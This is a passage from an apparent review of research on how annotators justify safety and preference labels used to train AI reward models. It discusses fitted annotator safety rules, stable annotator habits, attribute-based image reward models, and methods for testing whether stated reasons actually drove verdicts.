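The comments are better evidence of what the form leaves out than of what determined the ratings. Annotators commented on only 17 percent of the images they rated, and a third of the annotators never commented. An AI classifier found moral language in 24 percent of comments, but it was unreliable. On Reddit posts with human labels, its F1 score ranged from 24 to 54 percent, depending on the moral category.

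The abstract also states that guidelines shaped the moral judgments behind annotators' justifications. The study can't establish this, because all the annotators worked under the same guidelines. The paper describes the task as emphasizing neutrality, yet annotators were asked to draw on their "unique values" and personal experiences. This may well have encouraged moral and personal comments, but testing that would require a second group with different instructions.

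### Safety rules inferred from labels

Another approach is to infer annotators' reasons from their verdicts instead of asking for them. Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, applied it to the DICES conversations in three steps:

1. A language model marks which features each conversation contains, such as "user: asks for advice" or "model: changing the subject".
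2. An algorithm fits a rule to each annotator's verdicts, in the form "unsafe if (A and B) or (C and D)".
3. The researchers compare this rule with one fitted to the verdicts of safety experts.

The first tests of the method used AI annotators, and rules of this kind correctly predicted their verdicts 71 to 83 percent of the time. In a controlled test, GPT-4o was told to treat either weapons or drugs as safe, and the fitted models showed which instruction it had received.

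The paper distinguishes three sources of disagreement for the human annotators. One is that some people misunderstood the task and marked a safe reply as unsafe because the user's request was harmful, although they were supposed to judge only the reply. Another is that the policy was ambiguous, for example about whether a chatbot may change the subject or ask a follow-up question when a user raises a harmful topic.

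The third source is a difference in values. In one conversation, a user insisted that the Earth is flat, and the chatbot replied kindly, then changed the subject to Mount Everest. Millennials considered this unsafe, while older annotators were more likely to accept it. A developer could address these problems with clearer instructions, a clearer policy, and a decision about whose values should count.

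The researchers have to interpret each fitted rule to separate the three sources. Someone who rejects a polite reply to a racist request may have misread the instructions or may believe the chatbot should have objected. Oesterling and colleagues acknowledge that their models show what annotators disagree about but not why.

Annotators often seem to mix up the request and the reply. In Wang and colleagues' study, one annotator wrote, "The image isn't harmful but the prompt definitely is." The effect on a reward model depends on the label format. If annotators compare two replies to the same request, any penalty for the request applies to both and cancels out in the Bradley–Terry model. If they label each reply "safe" or "unsafe" separately, the penalty doesn't cancel, so the reward model may learn to penalize good refusals of harmful requests.

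### The item or the person

An explanation depends on who writes it as well as on the response. Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, measured this with four annotators who judged whether one sentence followed from another and explained each answer. They turned each label and explanation into a list of numbers and subtracted the part associated with the sentences. They then tested whether a classifier could identify the annotator from what remained.

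It was right 57 percent of the time with a single annotation, compared with 25 percent for random guessing, and 96 percent of the time with the average of 50 annotations. People therefore have stable habits, but a single explanation is only weak evidence of them because so much of it depends on the item.

Some of these habits concern style. One annotator wrote longer explanations than the others, and another used more words such as "might" and "could". The annotators also used the labels at different rates, so some of the variation may reflect differences in how they judged the sentences. A person can give the same plausible but mistaken reason every time, so a stable habit doesn't show that an explanation is true. If one annotator always mentions clarity, a developer could check whether that person's choices favour clear responses more than other annotators' do.

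### Finer feedback on generated images

A reward model that uses the wrong criteria can do worse than one that uses none. In *Beyond Thumbs Up/Down*, Collins, Kim and colleagues (2024) trained reward models on about 5,000 generated images that people had rated for overall satisfaction. One model learned to predict these ratings directly. The others first predicted scores for up to 12 attributes, such as whether the image was photorealistic or matched the nouns in the prompt, and then combined them into an overall score.

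The model without attributes better predicted people's ratings of new images. But when people compared the images each model scored highest in a new set, they preferred the two models' picks about equally often (26 and 25 percent of votes) and were unsure the rest of the time.

A second experiment used a fixed rule based on three attributes to define a good image. A model trained on those three did better than one trained only on the overall verdict, and adding other attributes made little difference. When the model had only attributes that the rule didn't use, its accuracy fell sharply. The same could happen to a reward model trained on reasons that annotators stated but didn't use, especially if its overall score depends only on those reasons.

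The experiments don't test this directly, because the attribute scores came from an AI system instead of the annotators. Errors in those scores, or the design of the reward model, could also explain the poor result in the first experiment.

### Which formats are most exposed

Annotators are most likely to invent reasons when they explain a verdict after giving it. They are less likely to do so when they describe the response itself, though their overall impression can still influence the description.

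| Format | How a reason could be wrong | Possible check |
|---|---|---|
| Written explanation after a choice | The annotator constructs a plausible reason | Remove the stated fault and ask again |
| One reason from a fixed list | The same, or the true reason isn't on the list | Allow a second reason and a comment |
| Yes/no answer on each criterion | The overall impression affects the answers | Change one criterion and see whether the other answers change |
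| Explanation written by an AI model from the verdict | It contains no report from the annotator | Ask the annotator |
| Choice or response time alone | The annotator states no reason, but an analyst may infer a wrong one | Vary one feature at random and measure its effect |

The simplest way to detect influences that people wouldn't report is to vary a feature at random. For example, a developer can measure the effect of position by shuffling the order of two answers. Records of gaze or mouse movements can also rule out a stated reason if they show that the annotator never looked at the relevant passage.

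Editing the response tests a stated reason more directly. Oesterling and colleagues tried a version of this with AI annotators. They used the fitted models to identify the features that had led to an "unsafe" verdict, had GPT-4o remove those features with as few changes as possible, and asked the annotators for a new verdict. The fitted models and the annotators agreed on most of the edited texts. Some edits added a disclaimer but left the dangerous content in place, so a person should check the edits. The researchers didn't repeat this test with human annotators.

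With human annotators, it would help to make a second edit that removes something unrelated, such as list formatting. If the stated fault influenced the verdict, removing it should change more verdicts than the unrelated edit does. The developer should also mix the edited responses with new ones, so that annotators are less likely to recognize them and change their verdict to appear consistent with the reason they gave.

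An annotator who rejects a response again after its stated fault is removed may still have given the original reason sincerely, because the response may have another fault. In the running example, the log contains 250 rejections for harm, and 100 of those responses are also false. Even if every annotator reported the harm sincerely, they would accept only 150 of the 250 once it was removed. If the developer asks for a reason again, annotators will record the other 100 as false, which reveals the overlap that the original log left out.
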